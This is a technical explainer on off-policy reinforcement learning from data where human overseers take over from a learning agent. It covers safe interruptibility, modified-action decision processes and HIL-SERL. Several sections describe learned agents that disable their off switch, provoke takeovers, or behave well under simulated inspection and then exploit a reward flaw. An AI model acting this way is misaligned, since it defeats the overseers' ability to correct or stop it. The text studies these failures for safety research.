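# Off-policy corrections for training on mixed human and agent control data

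## How human takeovers change the training data

Off-policy learning means learning about one way of acting from records of another. It is needed when a person supervising a machine that is still learning can take over the controls, as when a safety driver grabs the wheel or an operator steers a robot arm away from a mistake. The recording then mixes the machine's actions with the person's, and the rule the person followed for taking over and handing back control is usually unknown. An algorithm that treats the whole recording as the machine's own experience can badly misestimate how the machine would do alone. Off-policy corrections are meant to fix that estimate.

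### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state s (for a car, its position, speed and surroundings) and takes an action a (such as a steering angle), and the environment returns a numerical reward and a new state. One such step is a transition, and a sequence of transitions is a trajectory. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards, usually with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example that at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86.

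A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state if the policy chooses every action. The value of an action is the expected return if that action comes first and the policy chooses the rest. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes these values as V and Q, and describes actor-critic methods, which alternate between estimating values and improving the policy. The critic is the learned function that estimates Q, and the actor is the policy. Training makes the actor more likely to choose actions with high Q estimates, so errors in the critic soon affect the policy's behaviour.

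Most critics learn by bootstrapping, in which the training program moves the estimate for one step towards the reward plus the critic's own estimate for the next state. Errors in the estimate for one state therefore spread to earlier steps in the trajectory. The program usually draws its training batches from a replay buffer, which stores past transitions.

On-policy learning estimates the value of the policy that is producing the data, and off-policy learning estimates the value of a different one. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains the distinction by what the learner passes back along the trajectory. An on-policy learner passes back the value of the action the policy selected, while an off-policy learner may pass back the value of another action, such as the one with the highest estimated value. Engineers often choose off-policy methods for efficiency, since exploratory moves need not lower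 the value estimates. Human takeovers make these methods necessary, because part of the data comes from the human's policy.

### The mixed behaviour policy

In a takeover, which many papers call an intervention or an interruption, the overseer replaces the agent's action with their own for one or more steps. At each step, the agent policy π produces a proposed action, and the gate g, the overseer's switching rule, gives the probability of a takeover. While the human is in control, the human policy π_h gives the probability of each action they take. The executed action, the one that reaches the motors, depends on all three.

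Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, wrote down the distribution of executed actions for a driving agent with a human copilot. Their gate gives a yes or a no. With a probability in its place, the formula reads:

b(a|s) = π(a|s)(1 − g(s,a)) + π_h(a|s) Σ_a' π(a'|s) g(s,a')

The vehicle can execute an action a in two ways. Either the agent proposes a and the overseer accepts it, which is the first term, or the agent proposes some action a' that the overseer rejects, and the human then picks a. The sum gives the total probability of a rejection across all the actions the agent might propose. The resulting distribution b is the mixed behaviour policy that produced the log.

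Placing π_h outside the sum assumes that the human's choice depends on the state but not on the proposal just rejected. This assumption fits a driver who grabs the wheel and drives as usual better than it fits a person who nudges a robot arm a few centimetres from where it was heading. *BEE* (2026), a method for training robots with human corrections, instead models the correction as a function of the proposal.

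If the gate depends on the state alone, the sum collapses to g(s) and the formula becomes a plain mixture:

b(a|s) = (1 − g(s)) π(a|s) + g(s) π_h(a|s)

*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses this simpler form for people who supervise a simulated robot arm by smartphone. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a teacher program that guards a student program. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong) builds a general theory of interruption on it.

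Which form fits depends on what the overseer can see. A software filter can inspect every proposed action before it takes effect, but a person in a car mostly cannot. Li and colleagues write their gate as a function of the proposed action, yet in their procedure the human decides by watching the current state, and they found that takeovers tend to lag behind the faulty action. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) let both the gate and the human policy depend on recent history, because the people they recorded tended to step in after progress had stalled. In that case, no function of the current state alone reproduces b exactly. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) gives the broadest version, in which the executed action can depend on the agent's entire policy. This covers an overseer who first runs the agent in simulation and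 blocks it in reality if it misbehaves in the simulation.

### The ledge example

The consequences can be calculated in a small decision problem. At the start, the agent chooses between a detour, which returns 0.6, and a shortcut, which leads to a ledge. On the ledge, "slow" returns 1 and "fast" returns −1. Returns are not discounted. The agent proposes slow with probability 0.4 and fast with probability 0.6. The overseer leaves slow proposals alone, overrides a share h of the fast ones, and always plays slow while in control.

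The shortcut's unaided value, the expected return of the agent policy when nobody can take over, is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2, so the agent should clearly take the detour. When the overseer is present, a fast step goes through with probability only 0.6(1 − h), so the average return in the log is −0.2 + 1.2h, or 0.88 at h = 0.9. Anyone who ranks the two routes by their logged returns will choose the shortcut, and each trip without the overseer will then return 0.8 less than the detour.

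The ranking of the routes flips at h = 2/3. With a less attentive overseer (h below 2/3), the log still overstates the shortcut's value but ranks the right route higher. A more attentive overseer therefore makes the log less reliable evidence about the agent.

The amount of human control also does not determine the size of the bias. At h = 0.9, the overseer takes over on 54 per cent of visits to the ledge. Suppose a different overseer took over just as often, but at random, regardless of the proposal. A fast step would then go through with probability 0.46 × 0.6 = 0.276, the logged average would be about 0.45, and the routes would be in the correct order in the log. The two overseers take control equally often and play equally well once they have it, so the difference in bias comes from their gates.

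### Four distortions

The gap between 0.88 and −0.2 has more than one cause, and a method can remove one without removing the others.

Takeovers change how often each action appears in the data. On average, over a thousand visits to the ledge at h = 0.9, the agent proposes slow 400 times and fast 600 times, and the overseer overrides 540 of the fast proposals. The log then contains 940 slow steps and 60 fast ones, so the share of fast falls from 0.6 to 0.06. The average returns are still correct (1 for slow and −1 for fast), so only the action frequencies are distorted. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes the same effect for software filters that block unsafe proposals. A filter that falls back on one fixed safe action fills the data with that action, and a filter that moves each proposal to the nearest safe one concentrates the data along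 the edge of the safe set. Human overseers presumably favour certain corrections too.

They also change which states the agent gets to see. If going slow led on to a further stretch of path, the log would hold 940 arrivals there per thousand visits to the ledge, where the agent alone would manage 400. Xue and colleagues bound this shift for a gate that depends on the state. Write d_b and d_π for the discounted share of time spent in each state under the mixed policy and under the agent alone. Then:

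‖d_b − d_π‖₁ ≤ βγ/(1 − γ) · E‖π_h − π‖₁

The left side adds up the differences over all states and cannot exceed 2. The expectation on the right is the average disagreement between overseer and agent over the states that the mixed policy visits. β is the takeover rate, weighted by that disagreement, and runs from 0 to 1. Rarer takeovers therefore mean a smaller possible shift. At γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) equals 99, so with an average disagreement of 0.5 the bound falls below 2 only when β is under about 4 per cent. The bound therefore tells us almost nothing about the size of the shift in long tasks with a good deal of human help.

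Human takeovers also distort credit assignment. The agent chose the shortcut and nobody overrode that choice, but a learner that averages logged returns will credit it with 0.88, even though the human's actions account for the entire gain over −0.2. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in robot training in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They divide a successful trajectory with a takeover into a normal stretch, a stretch of poor agent actions and the human's recovery, and point out that standard training passes the reward for the final success back through all three. The critic then overrates the poor actions and the actor learns to repeat them.

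PACT looks for the poor stretch by its loss of progress towards the goal, lowers the critic's targets there, and pulls the actor towards the human's correction. On five real-robot tasks, its average success rate was 82.5 per cent, compared with 58.0 per cent for HIL-SERL, which adds human corrections directly to the replay buffer. The share of steps under human control was also lower, at 32.3 per cent compared with 47.1. On assembly, the hardest task, success rose from 10 to 62.5 per cent. The effect is large, but the comparison changes critic and actor together, so it does not isolate the harm done by misplaced credit.

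Misplaced credit can slow learning, and it can also teach the agent to provoke takeovers. Li and colleagues' critic estimates the value of the mixed policy rather than the agent's own. They note that an agent trained on this critic alone may learn to steer off the road when it is near the boundary, because this forces the human to take over and drive well. They therefore had to add a penalty for triggering takeovers.

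Human takeovers can also make a choice look worse than it is. In the example that opens Orseau and Armstrong's paper, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. On half of its trips outside it rains, and a human shuts the robot down and carries it in, for a reward of 0. The average trip then earns 0.5, less than sorting does, so the robot has a reason to stay inside that is unrelated to its task. Whether a log overstates or understates the value of a choice depends on whether the human's actions earn more or less than the agent's own would have.

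Finally, some actions disappear from the log altogether. At h = 1, the thousand visits include no fast steps. A return of −1 or 5 for fast would fit that log equally well, so the critic's estimate depends only on how it generalises. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a real case in which the buffer holds only the actions of a cautious safety policy. The critic is rarely trained on the task-directed actions, such as dragging a bag along a table, that it will have to evaluate in use.

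### What a log has to record

The choice of which action to store with the outcome matters more than it seems. Krasowski and colleagues list four options: (1) storing the proposed action with the outcome that followed; (2) doing the same, but adding a penalty whenever the filter intervened; (3) storing the executed action with its outcome; or (4) storing both the penalised record and the executed one when the filter rejects a proposal.

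Storing only the proposed action is dangerous because the critic credits the proposal with the result of the human's action. Of the 600 fast proposals on the ledge, 540 ended with a return of 1 because the human went slow, and 60 ended with −1. The average is 0.8, so fast looks almost as good as slow. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) calls the cause action aliasing, in which many different proposals lead to the same executed action and therefore to identical transitions, so the critic overvalues the unsafe proposals. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a proposition that a critic trained on executed actions estimates values for the policy with the filter in place, whereas a critic trained on proposals learns from next states that those proposals did not produce.

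The value of 0.8 for proposing fast is correct if this overseer is always present. Langlois and Everitt make the general point that recording the action before it is modified makes the modification part of the environment, which a learner will then take into account. That is sensible for a worn motor, because the wear will persist, but if the overseer will one day leave, the data will misrepresent the environment the agent then faces.

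Krasowski and colleagues found that a penalty improved training in their experiments. Subtracting a penalty c for every override makes the estimated value of fast 0.8 − 0.9c. When c = 2, the estimates for fast and the shortcut are both correct, at −1 and −0.2. But 2 is the difference between what the human obtained and what the fast step would have brought, and nobody observes the latter on an overridden step.

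| What the analyst uses from the ledge, h = 0.9 | Slow | Fast | Shortcut (average return) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action with the outcome | 1 | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| Executed action with the outcome | 1 | −1 | 0.88 |
| Executed action, overridden steps deleted | 1 | −1 | 0.74 |
| True values for the agent alone | 1 | −1 | −0.2 |

Deleting the human's steps, the obvious quick fix, leaves 400 slow steps and 60 fast ones. Their average is 0.74, still above the detour's, because the overseer has removed most of the agent's bad moves and none of its good ones. Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce its own bias.

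Storing the executed action gets the value of fast right, but it is not enough on its own. A log with 940 slow steps and 60 fast ones could come from a careful agent or from a reckless one with a busy overseer. A flag for who was in control distinguishes the two cases, since it marks 540 of the slow steps as the human's. Storing the proposed action also shows that the overseer rejected 540 of 600 fast proposals and none of the slow ones, which gives a direct estimate of the gate. Li and colleagues store the state, the proposal, the takeover flag and the human's action in their buffer. Storing the probabilities that the agent policy assigned at the time also helps, because the agent changes during training and its old policy can't be recovered from its new one.

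### The rival approaches

Researchers handle the takeovers in such a log differently. Some leave the data unchanged and rely on the choice of algorithm, since Langlois and Everitt prove that certain algorithms, given enough experience of every action, converge as if takeovers did not exist. *BEE* and similar systems store the action the human executed and train an off-policy critic on it as ordinary experience. Mandlekar and colleagues treat the human-controlled steps as demonstrations to imitate, and draw half of their training samples from them. Others treat a takeover as a sign that the agent acted poorly; *ReF-HIL* (2026) surveys methods that penalise the behaviour leading up to it or rate the human's action above the one it replaced.

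Importance weighting multiplies each logged return by the probability of its actions under the policy of interest, divided by their probability under the policy that produced them. It needs overlap, which the McGill University slides *Lecture 20* call coverage. This means that every action the policy of interest may take must have some chance of appearing in the data. Conservative objectives lower the estimated value of actions that are rare or absent in the log. *ROVE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots, attributes the need for this to critics' tendency to overestimate the value of actions missing from their training data. Behaviour regularisation keeps the learned policy close to the one that produced the data.

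These approaches differ on three questions: how overseers decide to take over (based on the agent's proposed action, the state, or the last ten seconds), which actions are missing from the data as a result, and whether the agent's unaided value can be estimated from a log in which a human was always ready to step in. In the ledge example, this value can be estimated at h = 0.9 because the log still contains 60 fast steps, which are enough to estimate the value of moving fast. At h = 1, estimating it requires knowledge from outside the log.

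## Value learning that ignores takeovers

The simplest way to handle takeovers is to leave the data unchanged and rely on the update rule. A takeover changes which action the machine executes, but not the effect of that action. Going slow on the ledge returns 1 whether the agent or the human chose it. If the learner stores each outcome under the executed action, every step gives it correct information about that action, even when the human was in control. Takeovers can still affect the update through bootstrapping, because the target for one step includes an estimate for the next, where the human may choose the action. If the learner bases that estimate on the action it would choose itself instead of the executed one, the target doesn't depend on the gate or the human policy, so no weights are needed to correct for them.

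### Q-learning and Sarsa on the ledge

Two classic algorithms differ in exactly this respect. Both keep a table with one estimate Q(s,a) for each state and action. After the machine executes a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s', they update the table as follows:

Q-learning: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max_a' Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)]

Sarsa: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)]

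The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. Q-learning uses the highest estimate at the next state, regardless of which action is executed there. Sarsa (short for state, action, reward, state, action) uses the estimate for a particular next action a'. Without an overseer, the agent executes whatever action it samples from its policy, so there is only one candidate for a'. An overseer can replace that action, so a' can be either the executed action or a sample from the agent policy.

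On the ledge at h = 0.9, all three versions learn from the executed steps that slow is worth 1 and fast −1. They disagree about the value of arriving on the ledge, and so about the shortcut. Suppose the agent proposes fast and the overseer plays slow instead. Q-learning passes back 1, the higher of the two estimates. Sarsa on the executed action also passes back 1, but only because of the human. Sarsa on the agent's own action passes back −1. Averaged over many visits, the results are:

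| Update rule | Next action in the target | Value of the ledge |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the one with the highest estimate | 1 |
| Sarsa on executed actions | the one that reached the motors | 0.88 |
| Sarsa on the agent's own actions | a sample from π | −0.2 |

Only the middle figure depends on h, as long as some fast steps still get through. For the last row, the learner can draw a new sample from the current policy, so this version works even if nobody recorded the proposals.

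The estimate stays at −0.2 while the policy is fixed. If the agent keeps learning, it shifts towards slow and the estimate climbs to 1. The estimate of Sarsa on executed actions also climbs to 1, because this overseer never overrides slow, so an agent that has learned to go slow no longer triggers takeovers. The bias on the ledge is therefore temporary, but the bias lasts when the overseer also replaces actions that would have been the best.

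### Safe interruptibility

In the previous section's example, a human shuts down the warehouse robot in the rain on half of its trips outside. Sarsa on executed actions gives going outside a value of 0.5, below the 0.6 for sorting boxes, so the robot learns to stay in. Q-learning stores a value of 0 for the shutdown action and 1 for carrying the box. It uses the higher of the two to update the value of going outside, so the robot learns to go out. Orseau and Armstrong separate interruptions from the agent's own actions by treating an interruption as a policy temporarily imposed on the agent rather than as an event in its environment.

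The interruption scheme has three parts. An initiation function I gives a score from 0 to 1 for whether the situation calls for an interruption, for example because the robot is at the edge of a cliff or an operator has sent a signal. An interruption policy π_INT chooses the actions during the interruption. A number θ_t between 0 and 1 scales the probability of interruption at time t. The agent follows π_INT with probability g(s) = θ_t·I(s), which is the gate, and its own policy otherwise. π_INT corresponds to the human policy. θ_t is a parameter of the machine, not the person, and sets how likely the machine is to obey once someone has pressed the button.

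An agent policy π is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence θ_t rising to 1 for which

V*(history) − V^π(history) → 0

V* is the best attainable value, and V^π is the value of the agent's policy. Both start from a history that the interrupted agent produced, and both assume no further interruptions. The definition requires the agent to eventually act as well as possible without takeovers, even though takeovers were frequent while it learned. A weaker version only requires the average gap between V* and V^π to go to zero.

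Maximising the return with interruptions included does not achieve this. In Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample, γ is 0.5 and the agent starts in a state where action b earns 0.9 and keeps it there, while action a earns 1 and leads to a second state. Action a also earns 1 in the second state, but an interruption forces b, which earns 0. Without interruptions the agent should always choose a, for a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If interruptions occur in the second state with probability 0.5 or more, this plan earns at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75, while staying in the first state earns 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. An agent that maximises the return it actually receives therefore stays in the first state, where it is never interrupted, and remains 0.2 short of the uninterrupted optimum. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Sarsa on executed actions can fail in this way, and that Sarsa on the agent's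 own actions, which they call Safe Sarsa, does not.

Their theorem for Q-learning says that it is safely interruptible under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and rewards are bounded.
- For each state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares do not, so the estimates can move as far as necessary and still settle.
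- The agent's own policy becomes greedy in the limit, meaning that it always picks the action with the highest estimate.
- The agent executes every action in every state infinitely often, in spite of the interruptions.

The proof is that under these conditions Q-learning's estimates converge to the same values no matter who chose the actions, and a policy that is greedy on correct estimates is optimal.

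The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a random exploratory action takes effect only if no interruption replaces it. If the agent explores with probability ε and has m actions, the chance of any one action is at least ε(1 − θ)/m. Orseau and Armstrong let ε and 1 − θ each shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state. Their product then shrinks as 1/n, and because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent tries every action infinitely often. If both shrank as 1/n, the sum of their products would be finite and the guarantee would fail.

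The takeover probability must therefore stay below one throughout learning and rise to one only in the limit. If the machine always obeyed in some state, it would never try the other actions there, and their value estimates would stay at their initial values. The rise can be very slow. A second schedule sets θ = 1 − c'/log t, where t is the total number of steps so far and c' is a constant of at most 1. At c' = 1, θ reaches 0.99 only after about 10^43 steps.

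This requirement is awkward in practice because designers must occasionally let through the actions that the overseer wants to stop. If the overseer presses a button that sends a signal to the software, the designers can at least set θ. They have no such control when a driver grabs the steering wheel, and a driver who reliably brakes for pedestrians makes the takeover probability one in the situations that matter most.

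Orseau and Armstrong also extend the result from finite tables to an idealised agent that no computer could run. This agent learns to act well in every computable deterministic environment, and it satisfies the weaker version of the definition when θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1). They leave open whether every algorithm can be made to satisfy the definition, and are unsure about policy search, which adjusts a policy directly to raise its return.

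### The objective decides, not the on-policy label

Langlois and Everitt study this question with a broader model. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds a function P_A(a|π,s), the probability that the machine executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call π the virtual policy, and they call the resulting distribution of executed actions the empirical policy, which is the same as the mixed behaviour policy b.

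They then ask which objective each algorithm optimizes in the limit. In an ordinary decision process, the following three objectives all lead to optimal policies, so the choice between them doesn't matter. When there are takeovers, the three objectives lead to different policies.

Reward maximisation is a search for the policy with the highest total return, measured with the overseer in place. Evolution strategies, for example, try variants of a policy and favour those with higher returns. Because the measured return includes the effects of every takeover, the resulting policy adapts to takeovers in any way that increases its return.

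Bellman optimality, the objective behind Q-learning, requires that each estimate equal the reward plus the discounted maximum at the next state:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[max_a' Q(s',a')]

This equation does not contain P_A, so its solution is the same as for the process without an overseer. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to this solution for any gate, even one that depends on the agent's entire policy, provided that the machine executes every action in every state infinitely often.

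The third objective, policy value, replaces the maximum with the value of the next action under the current policy, and requires the policy to be greedy on the resulting estimates. Like Sarsa, it has two versions. If the next action comes from π, the gate again drops out of the objective, and the solution is optimal for the process without an overseer. If the next action is the one executed, the estimates are correct for the agent and overseer together, but the policy still picks its current action as if nobody could override it.

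This last version may have no solution. In Langlois and Everitt's example, the agent can end the episode with a reward of 2 (action 1) or −2 (action 2), or collect 1 and choose again (action 3). The overseer forces action 2 only on an agent that always chooses action 3. As long as the agent sometimes chooses otherwise, action 3 has the highest value, so a greedy policy always chooses it. That triggers the overseer, the value of action 3 drops to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and action 1 becomes the better choice. Once the agent switches, the overseer stops intervening and action 3 again has the highest value.

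These results correct an explanation given in *AI Safety Gridworlds* by Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017). They found that an on-policy learner learned to disable its off switch while an off-policy learner did not, and they attributed the difference to whether the learner was on-policy. But Sarsa on the agent's own actions is on-policy, and it ignores takeovers just as Q-learning does. The next action used in the target predicts the behaviour. This also qualifies a suggestion by Krasowski and colleagues that storing executed actions may suit off-policy learners better than on-policy ones, since an on-policy learner can use such records too if it samples its next action from its own policy.

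Langlois and Everitt tested four learners in an environment with an overseer. The agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and gets the opposite of its choice 10 per cent of the time. It can then complete the task properly, for a reward of 0 in simulation or 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward function, for a reward of 1 or 3. Whenever the agent is about to act in reality, the overseer runs the agent's policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the overseer aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. Each learner reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The returns below follow from the rules of the environment.

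| Learner | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average return with overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploits | exploits | −2.6 |
| Sarsa on the agent's own actions | reality | exploits | exploits | −2.6 |
| Sarsa on executed actions | simulation | exploits | exploits | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |

The evolution strategy earns the most reward because its policy behaves well under inspection and exploits the flaw in the reward function afterwards. The two learners that ignore takeovers trigger them repeatedly. Langlois and Everitt nevertheless consider these learners arguably the best of the four, since they make the flaw obvious. That is a fair point about safety, but these learners depend entirely on the reward and learn nothing from the takeovers. Orseau and Armstrong explicitly assume that the reward function is correct.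 If the reward is wrong and the human's corrections are right, ignoring takeovers discards the better signal.

Two further tests used small grid worlds adapted from Leike and colleagues. In the first, an overseer may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent makes a detour to disable the off switch. Q-learning and Sarsa on the agent's own actions left the switch alone, while the other two learners disabled it. In the second, the agent can drink whisky for a small bonus, after which most of its moves are random and it struggles to reach the gold. The learners that had left the switch alone drank the whisky, because they planned as if they could still walk straight to the gold, while the other two avoided it.

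No learner got both tasks right, and none could have while treating modified actions the same way in both, so the engineer has to decide which modifications to ignore. If the engineer records the action as it was before the whisky took effect, the drunkenness becomes part of the environment and Q-learning learns to avoid the bottle. This works only if the modification depends on nothing but the policy's action probabilities in the current state. *Discovering Agents* (2022), a later causal analysis of the same model, notes that ignoring the override mechanism is generally suboptimal for the decision problem the agent actually faces. If the overrides come from an overseer who will eventually leave, this problem lasts only until then.

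### Several agents and deleted steps

When several agents learn at once, takeovers of one agent can distort what another learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake. Bob, in the car behind, never takes over. Adam does not dare to brake when Bob's car is close, and his braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to tailgate despite a small penalty. If snow then makes the road dangerous, Adam cannot safely slow down.

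The optimal policy can no longer serve as the standard here, because what is best for one car depends on the other. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility by two conditions. The agents must still explore everything infinitely often, and the distribution of the next update, given the current estimates, state and action, must not depend on θ. Q-learning meets both conditions if every agent sees and stores all the other agents' actions.

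Value learning that ignores takeovers fails if each agent stores only its own action. Suppose two agents each choose action 0 or 1, and earn 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. The second agent currently prefers action 1 but picks at random with probability ε, and interruptions force it to play action 1 with probability θ. The first agent's chance of a reward for action 0 is then (ε/2)(1 − θ). At ε = 0.2, this is 10 per cent without interruptions and 1 per cent at θ = 0.9. The first agent cannot distinguish its partner's interruptions from the environment, and taking a maximum over its own next actions does not remove their effect.

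El Mhamdi and colleagues propose that when any agent has been under human control, every agent receives a signal and leaves that step out of its learning. They prove that, given the state and the agent's own action, the remaining steps have the same outcome probabilities as in a system without interruptions. The proof requires that, once the state and all agents' actions are known, whether an interruption occurred gives no further information about the outcome.

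Deleting whole episodes violates this condition. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short note, gives an example in which action a is worth γ/3 and action b is worth γ/2. One of the states that a can lead to always triggers an interruption. Discarding every interrupted episode removes that state from the data and doubles the estimate for a to 2γ/3. The agent then prefers a to b, so it is interrupted more often.

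Deleting single steps is safer, but it is guaranteed to preserve only the outcomes of individual actions. On the ledge, the value of slow is still 1 and the value of fast is still −1, which is enough for Q-learning. The average return of the remaining steps is still too high, and correcting it would require weights for the deleted steps.

### Outside finite tables

The theorems apply to a learner that keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, sees the full state and can explore forever. Real systems usually meet none of these conditions.

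Exploration is the most immediate problem. Langlois and Everitt warn that an agent with a fixed share of random proposals may still fail to explore, since the theorem's exploration condition applies to executed actions and proposals must pass the gate first. Suppose the agent has learned to prefer slow and proposes a random action 5 per cent of the time. Alone, it would execute fast on one visit in 40. With the overseer at h = 0.9, it does so on one visit in 400. Learning from a stored log is worse still, because replaying the log never adds a new fast step.

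Multi-step targets allow takeovers to affect the value estimates again. Many practical systems add up several observed rewards before they bootstrap, because this speeds up learning. With a two-step target, Q-learning's estimate for the shortcut is 0.88 instead of 1, because it includes the observed reward on the ledge, which the human often produced. Leike and colleagues switched off multi-step targets in Rainbow, a neural-network relative of Q-learning, for this reason. With three-step targets, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky, as an on-policy learner would. Rainbow ignored the off switch, as the theory predicts, only after they also changed their code to update on the executed action.

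In large problems, the learner must also replace the table with a function that shares parameters across states, so an update for one state shifts the estimates for others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Baird's 1995 counterexample, a six-state problem in which the parameters of Q-learning with a linear function grow without bound. The cause is the combination of bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation, which researchers call the deadly triad. Any two are safe together. The case for ignoring takeovers relies on bootstrapping and off-policy data, so its guarantee no longer holds once function approximation is added.

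*Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (2025) shows that the parameters stay bounded if the learner chooses its actions by a particular randomised rule based on its own estimates, but a human who takes over does not follow that rule. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) discusses a convergence condition which suggests that exploration should stay close to the greedy choice. An overseer who steps in because the greedy choice is bad moves the data away from it. El Mhamdi and colleagues also worry that neural networks may overfit to the states that interruptions push the agent into.

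Hidden information does more damage, because it can make even the values of individual actions wrong. Suppose the ledge is icy on half of the visits, and the overseer can see the ice but the agent cannot. Fast returns 2 on dry ground and −4 on ice, so its average is still −1. The overseer overrides 90 per cent of the fast proposals on ice and none on dry ground. Of 600 fast proposals, the machine executes 300 on dry ground and 30 on ice, with an average return of about 1.45. Q-learning now ranks fast above slow, and more data of the same kind will not correct the mistake. The deletion proof does not apply here, because it assumes that takeovers carry no information about the outcome beyond what the recorded state contains.

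A memory of past observations can help the agent, since they may reveal part of what is hidden. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) cites work in which Q-learning on a window of recent observations converges to a nearly optimal solution under certain stability conditions. But takeovers also affect what the memory contains. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, trained a simulated drone with a recurrent network, which carries a summary of past observations from step to step. On overridden steps they removed the signal that rates the proposed action, so the actor received no credit or blame for an action the drone never executed. Their critic still learned from the returns of the executed trajectory, so it estimates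 returns for the drone with its overseers.

The drone nevertheless flew worse after it regained control. When Conrad and colleagues copied the memory from an interrupted flight into an otherwise identical uninterrupted one, collisions after that point rose by 4.6 per cent, although position and observations at the switch were the same. With networks that also received an override flag and the drone's own last proposal, 4 to 6 per cent of flights ended in a collision caused by the interruption, compared with 15 per cent for the standard network. The standard network had trained with the same overrides and the same correction to the actor, so correct credit assignment was not enough, and the drone coped better with takeovers when its network could detect them.

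### Ignoring takeovers is not estimating unaided value

All of these methods aim to learn good behaviour as if nobody would ever take over. How well the present agent would do alone is a separate question. At the ledge, Q-learning's value of 1 is correct for an agent that always goes slow, but the present agent still proposes fast 60 per cent of the time, and its value without takeovers is −0.2. If an engineer treats the 1 as a forecast and removes the overseer, each visit to the ledge will return 1.2 less than expected on average.

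The two figures become equal once the agent acts greedily on correct estimates, but the theorems guarantee this only in the limit and don't show when a particular agent is close. If the policy stays fixed, Sarsa on the agent's own actions estimates the unaided value, provided that the log contains some executed fast steps and the recorded state includes all relevant information.

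## Human-controlled steps as ordinary experience

Many teams that train robot arms now use a neural-network relative of Sarsa on the agent's own actions. Their critic learns from human-controlled steps exactly as it learns from the agent's steps, so a correction is one more observation of what an action does. A correction can be informative even if it isn't a good action. The policy doesn't have to copy it, so the agent can end up better than its overseer. However, the critic can mistakenly rate the steps before a correction as good because a human saved the attempt.

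### HIL-SERL

The reference system is HIL-SERL, described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024). It trains real robot arms on tasks such as inserting a memory card into a motherboard, fitting a timing belt and flipping an object in a pan. An operator watches the robot and can take over at any step with a 3D mouse. A classifier uses the camera images to give a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The operator takes over often at first and less as the policy improves.

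The system keeps two replay buffers. The demonstration buffer starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the RL buffer collects the steps from online training. The system stores human-controlled steps in both buffers but the agent's steps only in the RL buffer. Each training batch draws half its steps from each buffer.

The critic minimises this loss:

L_Q = E[(Q(s,a) − (r + γ E_a'~π Q̄(s',a')))²]

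Here a is the executed action, whether the human or the agent chose it, and Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the critic that keeps the targets stable. The next action a' comes from the agent policy π, even if a human was in control at s'. The gripper has its own critic, which uses the highest estimate at the next state, as Q-learning does. The actor learns to choose actions with high Q estimates, with a bonus for keeping its choices varied.

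Neither loss contains the takeover flag, the human policy or the gate. HIL-SERL therefore needs no assumption about when or why people take over. It does need the recorded state to include everything that affects the outcome, and the buffers to contain enough of the actions the agent would choose.

The agent can outperform the human because the critic compares actions by their expected discounted return. At γ = 0.98, a success after 50 steps has a discounted return of 0.36, and a success after 25 steps has one of 0.60. If one takeover shows a quick grasp followed by a clumsy insertion, and another shows the reverse, bootstrapping lets the critic combine the two quick halves. An imitation learning objective does not favor the quick halves over the slow ones.

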